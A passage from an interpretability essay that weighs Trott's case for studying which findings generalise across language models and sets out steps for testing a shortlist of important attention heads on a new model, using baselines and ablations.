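Trott considers the same objection and replies that a theory of which findings generalise would still be valuable, for two reasons. It would explain what makes two models similar or different, which is one aim of the science and a sign of its progress. And if automated tools described thousands of models, researchers would need a common vocabulary to make sense of the results.

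Neither reason depends on saving work, so this reply does little to dispute the practical point. But knowledge of earlier models could also help researchers catch errors in automated analyses. If an agent reported that a large language model had no induction heads, researchers would have good reason to check the agent's experiments, because these heads occur in so many other models.

### Checking a prior before using it

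Testing a prior requires a ranking of the new model, so the test saves no work on that model. It can show whether the prior is good enough to use on later models of the same kind. The researcher should fix the shortlist before seeing the new model's scores, and then:

1. Score each model twice, on separate prompts from the same source, to see how repeatable the top of each ranking is.
2. Match the components, by index number within a lineage and by attention patterns, weights or roles otherwise.
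3. Compare the number of important heads on the shortlist with the number expected by chance.
4. Compare it with a depth-only baseline by drawing random lists with the same number of heads in each layer as the shortlist. If these catch nearly as many important heads, the prior adds little beyond depth.
5. Ablate the shortlisted heads in the new model, both singly and together, and compare the damage with that from several random sets in the same layers.

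The last step should also cover heads that aren't on the shortlist, because otherwise the researcher can't count the important heads that the shortlist missed. In the invented example, ablating the other 86 heads one at a time on 100 prompts takes 8,600 forward passes. In a much larger model, the researcher could ablate the unlisted heads with the highest attribution scores and a random sample of the rest.
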